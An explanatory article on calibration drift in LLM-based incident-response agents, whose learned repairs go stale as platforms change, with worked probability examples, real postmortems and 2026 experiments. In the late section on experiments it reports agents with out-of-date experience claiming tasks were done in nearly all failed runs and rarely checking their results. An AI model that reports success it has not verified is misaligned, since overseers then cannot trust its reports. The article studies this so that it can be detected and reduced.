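# Calibration drift in LLM agents that learn from past incidents

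## Incidents, learned responses, drift and calibration

Calibration drift is the gradual loss of agreement between how confident a predictor is and how often it is right. It affects many kinds of statistical model, including the language-model agents that companies now use to diagnose and repair faults in running computer systems. These agents are large language models that can use tools to read logs, run queries and issue commands. They also draw on information they keep from earlier faults. Because the systems they maintain keep changing, a repair that was right last year can be wrong now, and an agent may still propose it with the same confidence.

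An incident is an unplanned fault or degradation in a running service that someone has to diagnose and repair. The platform is everything the agent operates on or through: the services, their dependencies, tools, permissions and the process for releasing new code. The platform also includes telemetry, which is the metrics, logs and traces that a system emits about itself.

### From alert to postmortem

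*Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (Roy, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) divides the life of an incident into detection, triage (deciding how urgent it is and who should take it), diagnosis and mitigation. On-call engineers, who take turns being reachable day and night, do most of this work.

An incident at Clerk, which handles sign-in for other companies' applications, illustrates how hard diagnosis can be. According to Clerk's *Postmortem* (2025), the company's cloud provider automatically upgraded Clerk's database by a minor version early on 14 September 2025. Load rose slightly, but latency did not. The alert came at 13:08 UTC the next day, when requests began to fail in large numbers. It reported a symptom without identifying the cause, which is how *Incident Management Guide*, a Google primer by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, recommends setting up alerts.

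Clerk's engineers then spent more than two days optimising queries, tuning the database and adding capacity. Several of these steps seemed to work for a while. The engineers also suspected a wave of fraudulent sign-ups, which was causing its own surges of load about every ten minutes. The connection metrics arrived only once a minute, too infrequently to show an event that lasted seconds. The actual cause was an old setting that made each of the many containers running Clerk's code close and replace its database connections every 15 minutes. The previous database version had granted new connections slowly, which happened to spread the replacements out. The new version granted them almost immediately, and the containers gradually began replacing their connections at the same time. On 18 September at 03:19, about 62 hours after the alert, the engineers changed the connection settings, adding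 random variation so that the replacements no longer coincided, and the load dropped immediately.

The upgrade was a silent change, meaning a platform change that produces no error or notice when someone tries the old usage. The database still accepted the 15-minute setting. Clerk's engineers froze releases during the incident as a normal precaution, but this made things worse because ordinary releases restart containers at staggered times and had been breaking up the bunching.

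The postmortem follows the repair. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines it as a written record of the incident, its impact, the actions people took, the root causes and the follow-up work. At Google, senior engineers review a draft, and the finished document goes into a repository of past incidents. Such a repository is the obvious thing for an agent to learn from.

An on-call agent goes through much the same stages as the engineer. Microsoft's *Automate Incident Response* describes the sequence for the company's Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the trade of keeping services running):

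1. The agent acknowledges the alert.
2. It queries the telemetry.
3. It compares the onset of the trouble with recent deployments, if it has access to the deployment history.
4. It searches its memory for similar incidents and what resolved them.
5. It forms hypotheses about the cause and tests each against evidence.
6. It proposes a repair or carries one out.

These agents usually work in a loop. In the design that Roy and colleagues tested, the model writes some brief reasoning, picks a tool, receives the output and reasons again, for at most 20 rounds.

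The memory search in step 4 can save a lot of time. In *The Long Game*, Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave their agent postmortems from an earlier run over a benchmark of operational faults, and its mean time to resolution fell by 38%. That is close to a best case, because they measured the agent on the same benchmark that the postmortems came from. But the search matches incidents by their symptoms, and Roy and colleagues point out that similar symptoms can have quite different causes, such as a hardware failure, a network problem or a software bug, which is why engineers collect more data before settling on one.

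### Where an agent keeps its experience

Experience can be stored in the model's weights, a database of past incidents, memory files and skills, instructions that people write, and the thresholds that determine when the agent may act alone. These are updated at different rates, and an agent may well use all five at once.

Weights are the model's numerical parameters. A company can change them by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples such as old incidents with their causes, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful repairs. Changing the weights is the slowest way for an agent to learn. Roy and colleagues, relying on earlier work at Microsoft, call fine-tuning costly and time-consuming, and note that a team has to repeat it whenever the base model is updated or the services change.

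A store of past incidents is a far quicker way for an agent to learn. The agent searches it for similar cases and reads the results before it answers. Microsoft's *Memory & Knowledge* describes an agent that waits until a conversation has been quiet for 30 minutes, then extracts the symptoms, the root cause, the steps that worked and the approaches that failed, and adds them to its index. Later searches rank past sessions on exactly the same resource first, which is sensible as long as the resource with that name still works the way it did. Elsewhere Microsoft reports moving away from its first memory system, which retrieved past sessions by text similarity, partly because text similarity turned out to be a weak proxy for relevance in this field.

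Memory files and skills are documents that the agent writes for itself. Microsoft's agent keeps an overview of about 2,000 characters, which the system loads at the start of every conversation, with links to longer notes on particular topics. The agent edits these files as it works and is supposed to remove outdated material. *Learned Skills*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, describes an agent that updates its files on more of a schedule. It rewrites its guide to using diagnostic tools every 30 investigations, which might take one company a week and another a year. It rewrites its map of the environment whenever someone adds, updates or removes an integration or capability. A change inside an account that is already connected does not obviously trigger either update, although an operator can order one by hand. As a safeguard, where the agent has live access, it checks patterns against the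 real environment and drops those it disproves.

Written instructions come from people and include runbooks (step-by-step procedures for known problems), architecture guides, and the skills that engineers write for AWS's agent, such as a fixed procedure for investigating a slow database. An edit can take effect almost at once, but someone has to notice that it is needed. Microsoft warns that outdated documents cause incorrect responses and advises reviewing them every quarter. Memory written by an agent can also go stale. Li and colleagues list silent staleness as an open problem of their own agent-written knowledge base, where a note about a required setting can remain after the setting is no longer required. Microsoft's product description therefore overstates the difference when it says that runbooks "go stale" while the agent's memory grows smarter.

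Thresholds for letting an agent act alone also come from a record of past success. Microsoft's agent has a Review mode, in which it proposes a change to the infrastructure and a person approves or denies it, and an Autonomous mode, in which it makes the change and reports afterwards. Microsoft advises watching the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks and then switching the patterns that people consistently approve to Autonomous, which it calls "graduated trust". The setting stays in force until somebody changes it, however much the platform has changed since.

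### The checkout example

In a hypothetical example, an online shop has an agent on call for its checkout. The checkout depends on a payment service with a connection pool, a limited set of open database connections that requests borrow and return. Several times in 2025, customers' payments time out and telemetry shows every connection in use. Each time, a fault in the payment service has stopped it returning connections to the pool, and a restart clears the problem. The agent learns to restart the payment service when payments time out and the pool has no free connections. Postmortems record this response, a memory file summarizes it, and after a month of approvals the shop lets the agent restart the service without asking.

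In 2026 the shop moves connection handling to a shared proxy between the services and the database. Such proxies are common. *Amazon RDS Proxy for Aurora*, for example, describes an AWS product that lets applications pool and share database connections. Payment timeouts with a full pool still occur, and they look much the same on the agent's dashboard. But all the services now share the pool, so a full pool no longer points to the payment service in particular.

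Two real incidents resemble this example. GitLab's *Git service errors caused by paused pgBouncer in Patroni sec cluster* (2025) records about 15 minutes in July 2025 in which 445,621 Git requests and 59,777 background jobs failed. The errors appeared in the Git and job-processing services, but the fault was in a connection pooler that a stalled maintenance procedure had left paused. Running the procedure again fixed it. Tracktile's *Root Cause Analysis — Service Degradation, March 3, 2026* (2026) traces an hour and three quarters of degraded service to a pooling configuration that had suited the company's previous architecture. Neither case involved a learning agent, so they support only the plausibility of the platform change in the example.

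### Three kinds of distribution shift

Machine-learning research has a compact vocabulary for such changes. Let x be what the agent sees, chiefly the alert and the telemetry, and let y be the true cause of the incident. P(x) is how often each pattern of symptoms occurs, P(y) how often each cause occurs, and P(y|x) the probability of each cause given the symptoms, which is what a diagnosis tries to get right. *SHIFT15M* (2021), a paper on a dataset built for studying shifts, sets out the definitions:

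- In covariate shift P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. The shop launches a mobile app, and patterns of timeout that were rare become common, but each pattern still has the same likely cause.
- In target shift, also known as label shift or prior probability shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. The developers fix most of the bugs that made the payment service hold on to connections, so that cause becomes rare. When it does occur it looks as it always did.
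- In concept shift, or concept drift, P(y|x) itself changes. The same symptoms now indicate a different cause.

*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) illustrates concept shift with certain hazy patches on chest X-rays, which might have counted as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

The categories are less separate in diagnosis than the list suggests. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) distinguishes problems in which x determines y, such as judging borrowers by their behaviour, from problems in which y determines x, such as medical diagnosis, where the disease produces the symptoms. Incidents belong with the diseases. Bayes' rule then ties the quantities together:

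P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / P(x)

so a change in how common the causes are also changes what a given symptom means. Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose that in 2025 the payment service was at fault in 60% of checkout incidents and something else in 40%, and that a full pool with timeouts appeared in 90% of the former and 30% of the latter. Given those symptoms, the probability that the payment service was at fault was 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12), or about 82%. If bug fixes bring its share of incidents down to 20%, the figure drops to 43%, although each cause produces its symptoms exactly as before. If instead the shares stay put and the shared proxy alters the symptoms, so that faults in the payment service fill the pool 10% of the time and faults elsewhere 90%, the figure is 14%.

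Platform drift is change in the platform over time that alters which diagnosis or action is right. It includes both changes just calculated, as well as one the notation doesn't cover, where the cause stays the same but the old repair no longer fixes it.

### Calibration, and two senses of calibration drift

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of cases in which it is right. In symbols, for every confidence level c between 0 and 1,

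P(correct | confidence = c) = c

If an agent names a cause with 80% confidence in 50 incidents, it should be right in about 40 of them. This definition of calibration covers only the system's top answer. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, also gives a stricter definition, in which the probability of every possible answer has to match how often that answer is correct, but the simpler definition is the relevant one for an agent that commits to a single diagnosis.

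Calibration is separate from accuracy. An agent that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but not very useful. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the networks of their day were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. They also found that a simple correction worked surprisingly well on most datasets. It rescales the model's scores by a single number, fitted on a set of cases with known answers. If those cases all date from 2025, the correction holds for incidents like those of 2025 but is not guaranteed to hold for later ones. Even a corrected model can be confidently wrong on particular kinds of cases. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) applied the same correction to its classifiers before searching for such errors, so that any it found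 would be systematic faults of the classifier rather than a result of poor calibration.

"Calibration drift" has a narrow sense and a wider one. In the narrow sense, which medical statisticians used for risk scores long before language models, confidence stops matching accuracy over time. Suppose the checkout agent stated 90% confidence in 40 diagnoses in 2025 and got 36 right, then stated 90% confidence in another 40 in 2026 and got 22 right. Its accuracy at that confidence level fell from 90% to 55%.

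In the wider sense, calibration drift covers behaviour that still fits an earlier platform, whatever confidence the agent states. Outdated behaviour and miscalibrated confidence can each occur without the other. An agent might rate its diagnosis at 50% and be right half the time, which is good calibration, but restart the payment service regardless because its outdated instructions tell it to. Another agent could choose the right repair every time after the move to the proxy but state only 60% confidence, so that only its calibration is wrong. The wider sense matters in practice because agents often state no confidence. In Microsoft's published sample messages, the agent proposes or reports a restart without giving a probability. Measuring drift in the narrow sense requires asking such an agent for one.

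Some papers from 2026 use "calibration drift" in other senses. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, studies how a model's confidence changes over five turns of one conversation as it builds on its own earlier answers. The results differ between models and rest on 15 questions per model in the main condition. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, ask whether longer reasoning before an answer makes a model overconfident. For the one model they tested at several lengths, calibration error fell from 0.104 to 0.015 between light and heavy reasoning, which they acknowledge does not match the U-shaped curve in their definition. In both studies, the model's own text grows while the questions and correct answers stay fixed. When an agent's platform changes, the correct answer can change while the agent's stored knowledge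 stays the same.

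## How a platform change makes a learned response wrong

A learned response depends on facts about the platform that may be undocumented. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reusable agent skills, defines a skill as S = (C, π, T, R), where C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the policy that chooses the actions, T is the condition for stopping, and R is the interface through which the agent calls the skill.

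For the checkout agent, C is "payments time out and the pool has no free connections", π is "restart the payment service" and T is "the timeouts stop". By definition, C depends only on the agent's observations and its goal. It does not include the assumption that only the payment service uses the pool. When the shop moves to a shared proxy, C is still true the next time the pool is full, and the agent restarts the payment service as before.

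### The same symptom with a different cause

Similar symptoms can have different causes even on a stable platform, as Roy and colleagues pointed out. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an alert in Microsoft's email service that reported failed connections to a front-end server. The machine had run out of network ports and could no longer look up host names. An agent learns the usual cause of an alert on its own platform, and a platform change can make a different cause usual while the alert stays the same.

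Suppose the shop has 50 incidents in 2025 in which payments time out and the pool is full, and the payment service is at fault in 40 of them. After the proxy arrives there are another 50, and the payment service is at fault in 10. Writing A for "the payment service is at fault" and x for the symptom:

P(A|x) before = 40/50 = 80%

P(A|x) after = 10/50 = 20%

After the platform change, an agent that learned from the first 50 incidents still states 80% confidence that a restart will fix the fault. But 40 of its 50 restarts leave the real fault in place, so its stated confidence is 60 percentage points too high. More incidents from 2025 would not have helped, because even 500 of them would only have made the agent more certain of the 80% figure.

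### The same causes in different proportions

Chen and colleagues list two kinds of incident in which email messages sat in a submission queue for a long time. One, caused by an invalid setting that a customer had entered, occurred 11 times in 15 days. The other, caused by a network problem that cut off the authentication service, occurred 22 times within a week. The most likely cause of a stuck queue therefore depended heavily on the week, and an agent that learned during either burst would probably have misjudged how common each cause was for the rest of the year.

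A change in the mix of causes can leave an agent's overall accuracy untouched. In the checkout example, let A again be a fault in the payment service and B any other cause. A produces the symptom 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and at first they are equally common:

P(A|x) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.50 = 80%

The developers then fix most of the bugs in the payment service, and A's share of incidents falls to 10%:

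P(A|x) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

Suppose an agent diagnoses A whenever it sees the symptom and B otherwise. In 100 incidents before the bug fixes, it gets 40 of the 50 A cases and 40 of the 50 B cases right. In 100 incidents afterwards, it gets 8 of the 10 A cases and 72 of the 90 B cases right. Its accuracy is 80% both times. But the agent restarts the payment service only when it diagnoses A, and 40 of its 50 A diagnoses are right before the fixes, compared with 8 of 26 afterwards. Testers have to score each action separately to find the problem.

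If the causes still produce their symptoms at the old rates, the shop can correct the agent's probabilities by putting each cause's new share of incidents into Bayes' rule. If the proxy has changed those rates too, this correction won't work, and the shop needs incidents from the new platform with confirmed causes.

### A bound on the error after a shift

A well-known theorem limits how much worse a learned rule can do after its environment changes. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for rules that choose between two answers, such as "the payment service is at fault" and "it is not". In words, the error on the new platform is at most the error on the old one, plus a measure of how different the inputs look, plus the lowest total error that any single rule could achieve on both platforms. In symbols, for a rule h from a class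 of rules H:

ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½ d(old, new) + λ

λ = min over h′ in H of [ε_old(h′) + ε_new(h′)]

Here ε is the share of cases a rule gets wrong. The quantity ½ d is the largest change, across all pairs of rules in H, in how often the two rules disagree when the inputs come from the new platform instead of the old one. Telemetry alone is enough to estimate d, but estimating λ requires confirmed causes from the new platform.

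The bound can be too loose to be useful when P(y|x) changes, as the 50 timeouts before the proxy and the 50 after it show. All 100 incidents look alike, so d is zero. The agent's old error was 0.2. With only one pattern of symptoms, the only possible rules are always blaming the payment service and never blaming it. Always blaming it gives an error of 0.2 before the proxy and 0.8 after, while never blaming it gives 0.8 before and 0.2 after. Both pairs add up to 1, so λ is 1. The bound is therefore 0.2 + 0 + 1 = 1.2, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1. Leaving λ out because it is hard to measure assumes that the same symptoms still have roughly the same causes.

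Drift monitors that check only inputs have the same weakness. *McUDI* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the distribution of a failure-prediction model's most important inputs has changed, because having engineers label the data is expensive. Such a monitor might well detect the bug fixes in the payment service, after which full-pool timeouts fall from 50% of incidents to 26%. It would detect nothing if the proxy changed only the cause of the timeouts.

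### Changes to telemetry and tools

Sometimes the fault and its repair stay the same, but the data the agent sees changes. Suppose the shop renames the metric for connections in use. A query for the old name returns nothing, and if the agent's script counts an empty result as zero, the connection pool appears unused during an outage. If the agent has learned to rule out the payment service whenever a certain log contains no errors, dropping that log can also mislead it.

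Resampling is harder to spot because the numbers still look plausible. If a connection pool is full for six seconds of a minute and 30% in use for the other 54, per-second readings reach 100%, but the one-minute average is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 30 = 37%. A rule with a 95% threshold would not fire on that average. Clerk's engineers had a comparable problem with connection metrics that arrived once a minute.

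New telemetry can also make instructions outdated. Chen and colleagues mention a Microsoft dashboard for "poisoned messages", which can disrupt the mail system. Engineers added a table of exceptions to the dashboard, with the exception behind an alert usually at the top, but they did not immediately add checking the table to the troubleshooting guide. Someone following the old guide could still find the fault, but more slowly.

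A tool can change while the agent's old call stays valid. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists several such changes. A service renames a field from "attendees" to "guests", reverses a priority scale so that 4 is the highest value instead of 1, or starts counting a duration in seconds instead of minutes. Interfaces in use today already differ on such points. In the documentation and connectors for the task manager Todoist, priority 1 is the highest in some places and 4 in others. In the experiments reported in *Experience Rot*, agents with out-of-date experience did worse than agents with none.

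For an on-call agent, a reversed scale could send outage tickets to the bottom of the queue. A change of unit from minutes to seconds could be worse, because an agent that has learned to give the payment service 5 minutes to finish its open payments before a restart would give it 5 seconds.

The agent cannot count on an error message to warn it that a learned response has become wrong. Xu and colleagues cite SilentProbe, an earlier test of production interfaces, in which calls that broke 44 of the 61 rules found only in written documentation failed silently. This happened with none of the 111 rules that a machine could check. Four of the five endpoints tested also ignored a parameter they did not recognise. Jiang and colleagues list breaking when an interface changes as a weakness of skills written as code, but a crash at least shows that the script needs attention.

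### Dependencies, owners and permissions

*Incidents During Microservice Decomposition* (2025) is a case study of Carbon Health, a healthcare company that recorded over 100 incidents in five years while its software architecture changed greatly. Decomposition means splitting a large program into small services that run separately. After the split, a function call that used to stay inside one program crosses a network, where it can time out, and another team may own the code it calls. The component identified as the cause in a postmortem from before the split may no longer exist.

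Faults in dependencies are difficult for a model to explain even when the platform has not changed. In *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4*, Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) asked the engineers who owned 28 incidents to score model-generated explanations from 1 to 5 for correctness. Most of the lowest scores were for incidents that engineers had linked to another incident that caused them. Excluding these incidents raised the best model's average from 2.47 to 2.95. An agent that learned the dependencies before a platform change has the added problem that its knowledge of them is outdated.

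The right team to call about a problem depends on who owns the component. *Breaking the Cycle of Recurring Failures* (2024), a paper on older banking systems, describes responsibility spread over several teams that each look after an isolated component. In the checkout example, the agent has learned to call the payments team about a full pool. If the shop gives the proxy to an infrastructure team, that call goes to a team that can no longer fix the problem.

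An agent's permissions can lead it to repeat an old repair. It may still be allowed to restart the payment service but not to change the new proxy. Even if it correctly diagnoses a fault in the proxy, the only repair it can make is then the wrong one, and it might make that repair anyway if its instructions push it to act.

### When a safe repair becomes harmful

Before the proxy was added, restarting the payment service reset connections that no other service used. Now the restarted service has to reopen its connections through a proxy that may already be full. There it competes with logins and orders, so the restart can spread the problem to parts of the shop that were working. In a real incident at Clerk, a release freeze, which is normally a safe precaution, made the incident worse.

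The shop still permits automatic restarts, although staff gave that permission when a restart affected only one service. Jiang and colleagues list a related security threat: an attacker who controls part of a skill's environment, such as a web page it visits, can make a once-safe skill harmful without editing it. An ordinary upgrade can also accidentally make an unedited skill harmful.

### How often changes cause incidents

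Platform changes also cause many of the incidents that the agent has to handle. Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fight Production Incidents*, studied high-severity incidents in a large cloud service and the postmortems that followed. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, use the resulting distribution of causes to decide which faults to inject in their benchmark for on-call agents:

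| Cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---:|
| Code bug | 27.0% |
| Dependency failure | 16.4% |
| Infrastructure | 15.8% |
| Deployment error | 13.2% |
| Configuration bug | 12.5% |
| Database or network | 10.5% |
| Authentication failure | 4.6% |

Code and configuration bugs together account for 39.5%, and deployment errors bring the total to 52.7%. Not all of these came from recent changes, since a bug can be in the code for years before something triggers it. But according to Satarin's (2023) slides on the study, engineers resolved 47% of the configuration bugs by rolling back, which suggests that many of those bugs were recent. Rolling back was also the most common remedy overall, at 22.4%.

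When an incident follows a release, the release may therefore have caused the fault, outdated the agent's usual response, or both. A rollback has the advantage of restoring the platform on which the agent learned. The percentages don't measure how often a change made an older response wrong, because Ghosh and colleagues classified the causes of incidents.

According to Microsoft's summary of the study, nearly 80% of the incidents caused by code or configuration bugs ended before anyone fixed the code or configuration. Satarin instead applies the figure to all the incidents. His reading is consistent with the percentages for all incidents, since code fixes ended 7.9% and configuration fixes 13.2%, leaving 78.9% that ended in other ways.

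The figures come from 152 incidents in one product, Microsoft Teams, and exclude about 35% of the candidate incidents, which lacked a complete postmortem. Giving each incident one cause is also a simplification. *AutoARTS*, based on more than 2,000 incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud, describes the practice as error-prone and inadequate for capturing every contributing factor.

### Two biases in incident history

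Postmortems lead to repairs. If the repairs work, the best-documented faults are the least likely to recur unchanged, so an agent that studies postmortems is partly studying problems that people have already fixed.

How much an outdated response matters depends on how often and how soon incidents recur. Of the 653 incidents that Chen and colleagues collected over a year from Microsoft's email service, 24.96% had a new category of root cause, and the rest repeated a known one. Of the recurring incidents, 93.8% came back within 20 days, though bursts such as the 22 incidents in one week probably account for much of that figure. Zhang and colleagues, who worked with about 100,000 incidents from more than a thousand services, found a close match in the history for only 18.8% of incidents and almost no match for 10.7%. They measured how similar the incident descriptions were, whereas Chen and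 colleagues used categories that engineers had assigned by hand.

Slow repairs help to explain the quick repeats. Zhang and colleagues note that a product fix, or getting customers to apply a patch, can take weeks to months. The record of a fault is useful until the repair is in place, and then loses much of its value. Chen and colleagues account for this in their search by multiplying the similarity between two incidents by e^(−0.3t), where t is the time between them. If t is in days, an incident from ten days ago keeps about 5% of its weight. Zhang and colleagues' search ignores age, so, as they acknowledge, it cannot favour a newer incident when an old root cause is out of date. Age is only a rough guide, though, because a new release can invalidate a lesson learned the day before, while an old lesson about a certificate that expires once a year may still be right.

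The bias is weaker where nobody makes the repair. *Breaking the Cycle of Recurring Failures* reports three separate incidents in its banking data in which storage ran out, and attributes the recurrence to a process that logs and categorises incidents without properly investigating their causes. In *Mining Root Cause Knowledge from Cloud Service Incident Investigations for AIOps*, Saha and Hoi (2022) examined over 2,000 investigations at Salesforce and found repeated incidents throughout the several years covered. The repeats took about as long to resolve as other incidents, which they attribute largely to the lack of a system for reusing earlier findings.

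The agent's own work introduces another bias. Suppose 60 of the shop's 100 incidents are connection leaks that a restart clears, and the other 40 are harder. The agent clears 50 of the leaks so quickly that nobody writes a postmortem. The record now holds 10 leaks and 40 harder incidents, so the share of leaks has dropped from 60% to 20% even though the platform has not changed. An agent that learns from this record will underestimate how common leaks are. The developers may also never fix the leak, because the restarts hide it from them.

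This argument rests on arithmetic, but other tools have left a similar gap in real records. In *What bugs cause production cloud incidents*, Liu and colleagues (2019) found that few incidents at Microsoft came from mistakes in configuration files, which they attributed to effective tools that catch most such mistakes before release. A record of production incidents contains only the faults that got past every earlier defence, and an agent that repairs faults without leaving a postmortem also keeps those faults out of the record.

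### Listing the assumptions

Before replaying any incidents, a tester can list what the agent has learned and the platform conditions each item depends on. The table does this for the checkout agent and includes an empty row to copy for other systems.

| Learned item | Assumption behind it | Change that would break it | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeouts with a full pool mean a fault in the payment service | Only the payment service uses the pool | Several services start sharing it | Compare confirmed causes of this symptom before and after the change |
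| The payment service causes most checkout incidents | The mix of causes is stable | Bug fixes, new features or different traffic | Count confirmed causes each month, including incidents the agent resolved alone |
| The pool is in trouble above 95% | The metric keeps its name, unit and sampling interval | A rename, or a switch to one-minute averages | Fill the pool in a test copy and see whether the agent's query shows it |
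| Outage tickets get priority 1 | 1 is the highest priority | The ticket system reverses its scale | File a test ticket and read back the stored priority |
| The payments team handles a full pool | That team owns the pool | Another team takes over connection handling | Compare the agent's contact list with the current list of owners |
| The agent can carry out the repair it needs | The repair is within its permissions | Control of connections moves to the proxy | List the permissions each current repair requires and try them in a test copy |
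| A restart needs no approval | It affects only the payment service | A restart begins to disturb shared connections | Restart the service under load in a test copy and watch the other services |
| | | | |

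## Whether agents notice that their experience is out of date

An agent could guard against these changes by reading the current documentation before it reuses an old call, or by checking afterwards that its action worked as intended. In experiments from 2026, agents with earlier experience rarely did either when the platform accepted the old usage without an error. When old calls could return errors, agents usually recovered over the next few tasks, but they were slow to correct what they had stored.

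### A test with two versions of each service

Xu and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled of these experiments. They built a small calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail of the interface. For example, one version of the calendar takes an event's end time and the other takes its length in minutes. In every case, the service replies to a request in the old form as if it were correct, but ignores any field it does not recognise and reads every number according to its current meaning.

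Each run ends with a task such as scheduling a meeting, and a program checks whether the stored result matches the request. The no-experience arm consists of this task alone. In the other two arms, the agent first does a similar task in the same conversation. Xu and colleagues discarded failed attempts at this earlier task, so the experience was always correct when the agent acquired it. Both tasks run on the same version in the valid-experience arm, while the version changes between them in the out-of-date arm. The researchers ran every change in both directions with the same tasks, so an arm could not look worse just because one version was harder.

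The agent can always search the current documentation, and its tool definitions always belong to the current version. Six models took part: Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Muse-Glimmer-30B, and the "Flash" versions of DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8. There were 12,624 runs, of which the researchers excluded 136, nearly all because the agent never managed the earlier task. Success rates on the final task were:

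| What the agent can look up | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Incomplete documentation, which gives a number's range but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete documentation, the only place that lists the fields and values | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Complete documentation, with the current fields and values also in the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
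| Complete documentation of a number that has changed its meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |

The incomplete documentation contains statements such as "priority is an integer from 1 to 4", without indicating whether 1 or 4 is the most urgent. In the arms with experience, the user's earlier request had explained what the values meant in the version running at the time. Agents without that experience had to guess, and usually guessed the common convention. They succeeded every time when the service counted January as month 1, but only 40% of the time when it counted January as month 0. Agents with valid experience did not have to guess. In the arm with out-of-date experience, every agent used the old meaning in its first attempt, which was wrong for the new version.

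Out-of-date experience did harm even when the documentation was complete. About half the runs failed although the definition given to the agent listed the new field. When the mail service changed whether it replied to the sender or to everyone by default, however, agents with out-of-date experience succeeded every time, because they always specified the recipients.

When agents with out-of-date experience failed, they almost always reported that the task was done. They did so in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation and 405 of 438 with incomplete documentation. If the successful runs also ended with such a report, a claim of success from agents with out-of-date experience and incomplete documentation was right only about a quarter of the time, compared with nearly always when the experience was valid. The agents stated no percentages, but for someone who reads only the final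 message, this is calibration drift in the narrow sense.

### Copying the earlier call

Agents without experience searched the documentation before their first attempt in every run where only the documentation listed the fields, and in 70% of runs where the meaning of a number had changed. At most 6% of agents with experience did so, whether or not that experience was valid.

The agents' written reasoning was just as similar in the two arms. Among runs with any text before the first attempt, 24% of those with valid experience and 25% of those with out-of-date experience referred to the earlier task. A typical remark from Inkling was "I already know from the docs that priority 1 is the highest." In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the current definition no longer listed a field but used it anyway, reasoning that the tool had accepted it before.

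Old documentation left in the conversation cannot explain most of this, because the agent's earlier call was enough to cause it. In 135 of 144 earlier tasks with a renamed field or changed structure, the agent had not searched the documentation, yet its first attempt at the next task repeated the old field in 61% of those runs.

Success depended mostly on whether the agent read back the stored result. In the runs where the tool definition listed the current fields or values, or where complete documentation explained a changed number, 97 agents made the old call and then checked the result, and 94 of them recovered. Another 184 made the old call and did not check, and 183 of them failed. Qwen3.8-Flash read back after every change it made. When the definition listed the current fields, it succeeded every time, although 88% of its first attempts used the old form. MiniMax-M3 never read back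 and succeeded in 5% of runs. Qwen was no better at noticing the change in advance, but it caught the error by checking afterwards.

For an on-call agent, the equivalent is to check that the timeouts stop after a restart. This is harder than checking a calendar entry, which can be confirmed immediately. In the Clerk incident, several repairs seemed to work for a while before the trouble returned.

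### Notes, skills and longer histories

Few deployed agents keep all their experience in a single conversation. Xu and colleagues therefore tested storing it elsewhere, using final tasks that depended on information from an earlier task. For example, a user might say in the earlier task that two people are "my review panel", and later ask for a meeting with the panel. Agents that weren't given the earlier task completed only 3–10% of these final tasks.

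When the experience was in the conversation, success fell from 100% with valid experience to 47% with out-of-date experience. It fell from 99% to 72% when the agent used a memory file it had written for itself, from 96% to 76% when it received only the three entries of its notes that best matched the request, and from 91% to 61% when it had a reusable script plus a note.

Agents nearly always remembered the right people, and the failures came from how they passed the names to the calendar. The old field or value appeared in 60–73% of the memory files and in 92% of the notes that accompanied scripts. Agents that worked from notes searched the documentation in 24–34% of runs, compared with 2% for agents that worked from the conversation. This may partly explain why notes did less harm, though Xu and colleagues did not test it.

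More practice made the problem worse. The success rate with out-of-date experience fell from 46% after one earlier task in the conversation to 33% after three and 26% after ten, while the rate with valid experience stayed between 97% and 100%. An on-call agent that has restarted the payment service fifty times may therefore be less likely to check whether its experience is out of date than one that has restarted it once, though nobody has tested a history that long.

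### Which remedies worked

Xu and colleagues tried several additions to the agent's instructions and tools. The success rates below are for agents with out-of-date experience in the conversation. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls per task, complete documentation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 46% | 23% | 4.0 |
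| Version number and notice of an update | 50% | – | 3.9 |
| Standing instruction to read the documentation before any change | 29% | – | 4.0 |
| The same instruction in the request itself | 99% | 25% | 3.7 |
| Documentation in the standing instructions | 54% | – | 3.5 |
| Documentation in the tool description | 55% | – | 3.6 |
| Documentation in the request itself | 99% | – | 2.9 |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 69% | 6.5 |
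| Every change returns the stored object | 79% | – | 4.6 |

Only 7% of agents looked at the documentation, although the update notice gave a date and pointed to it. Adding a version label to memory files also helped little, reducing the gap between valid and out-of-date experience from 27 to 20 percentage points. Placing current documentation beside the file reduced it to 10.

The standing instruction to read the documentation did more harm than good. Agents obeyed it in 98% of earlier tasks but only 4% of final tasks. They may have treated the old documentation they had just read as sufficient. The same words worked almost perfectly when they came with the request. Xu and colleagues cite another group's related finding that agents rarely used helpful information they came across in their environment but did use it when it was in the task prompt.

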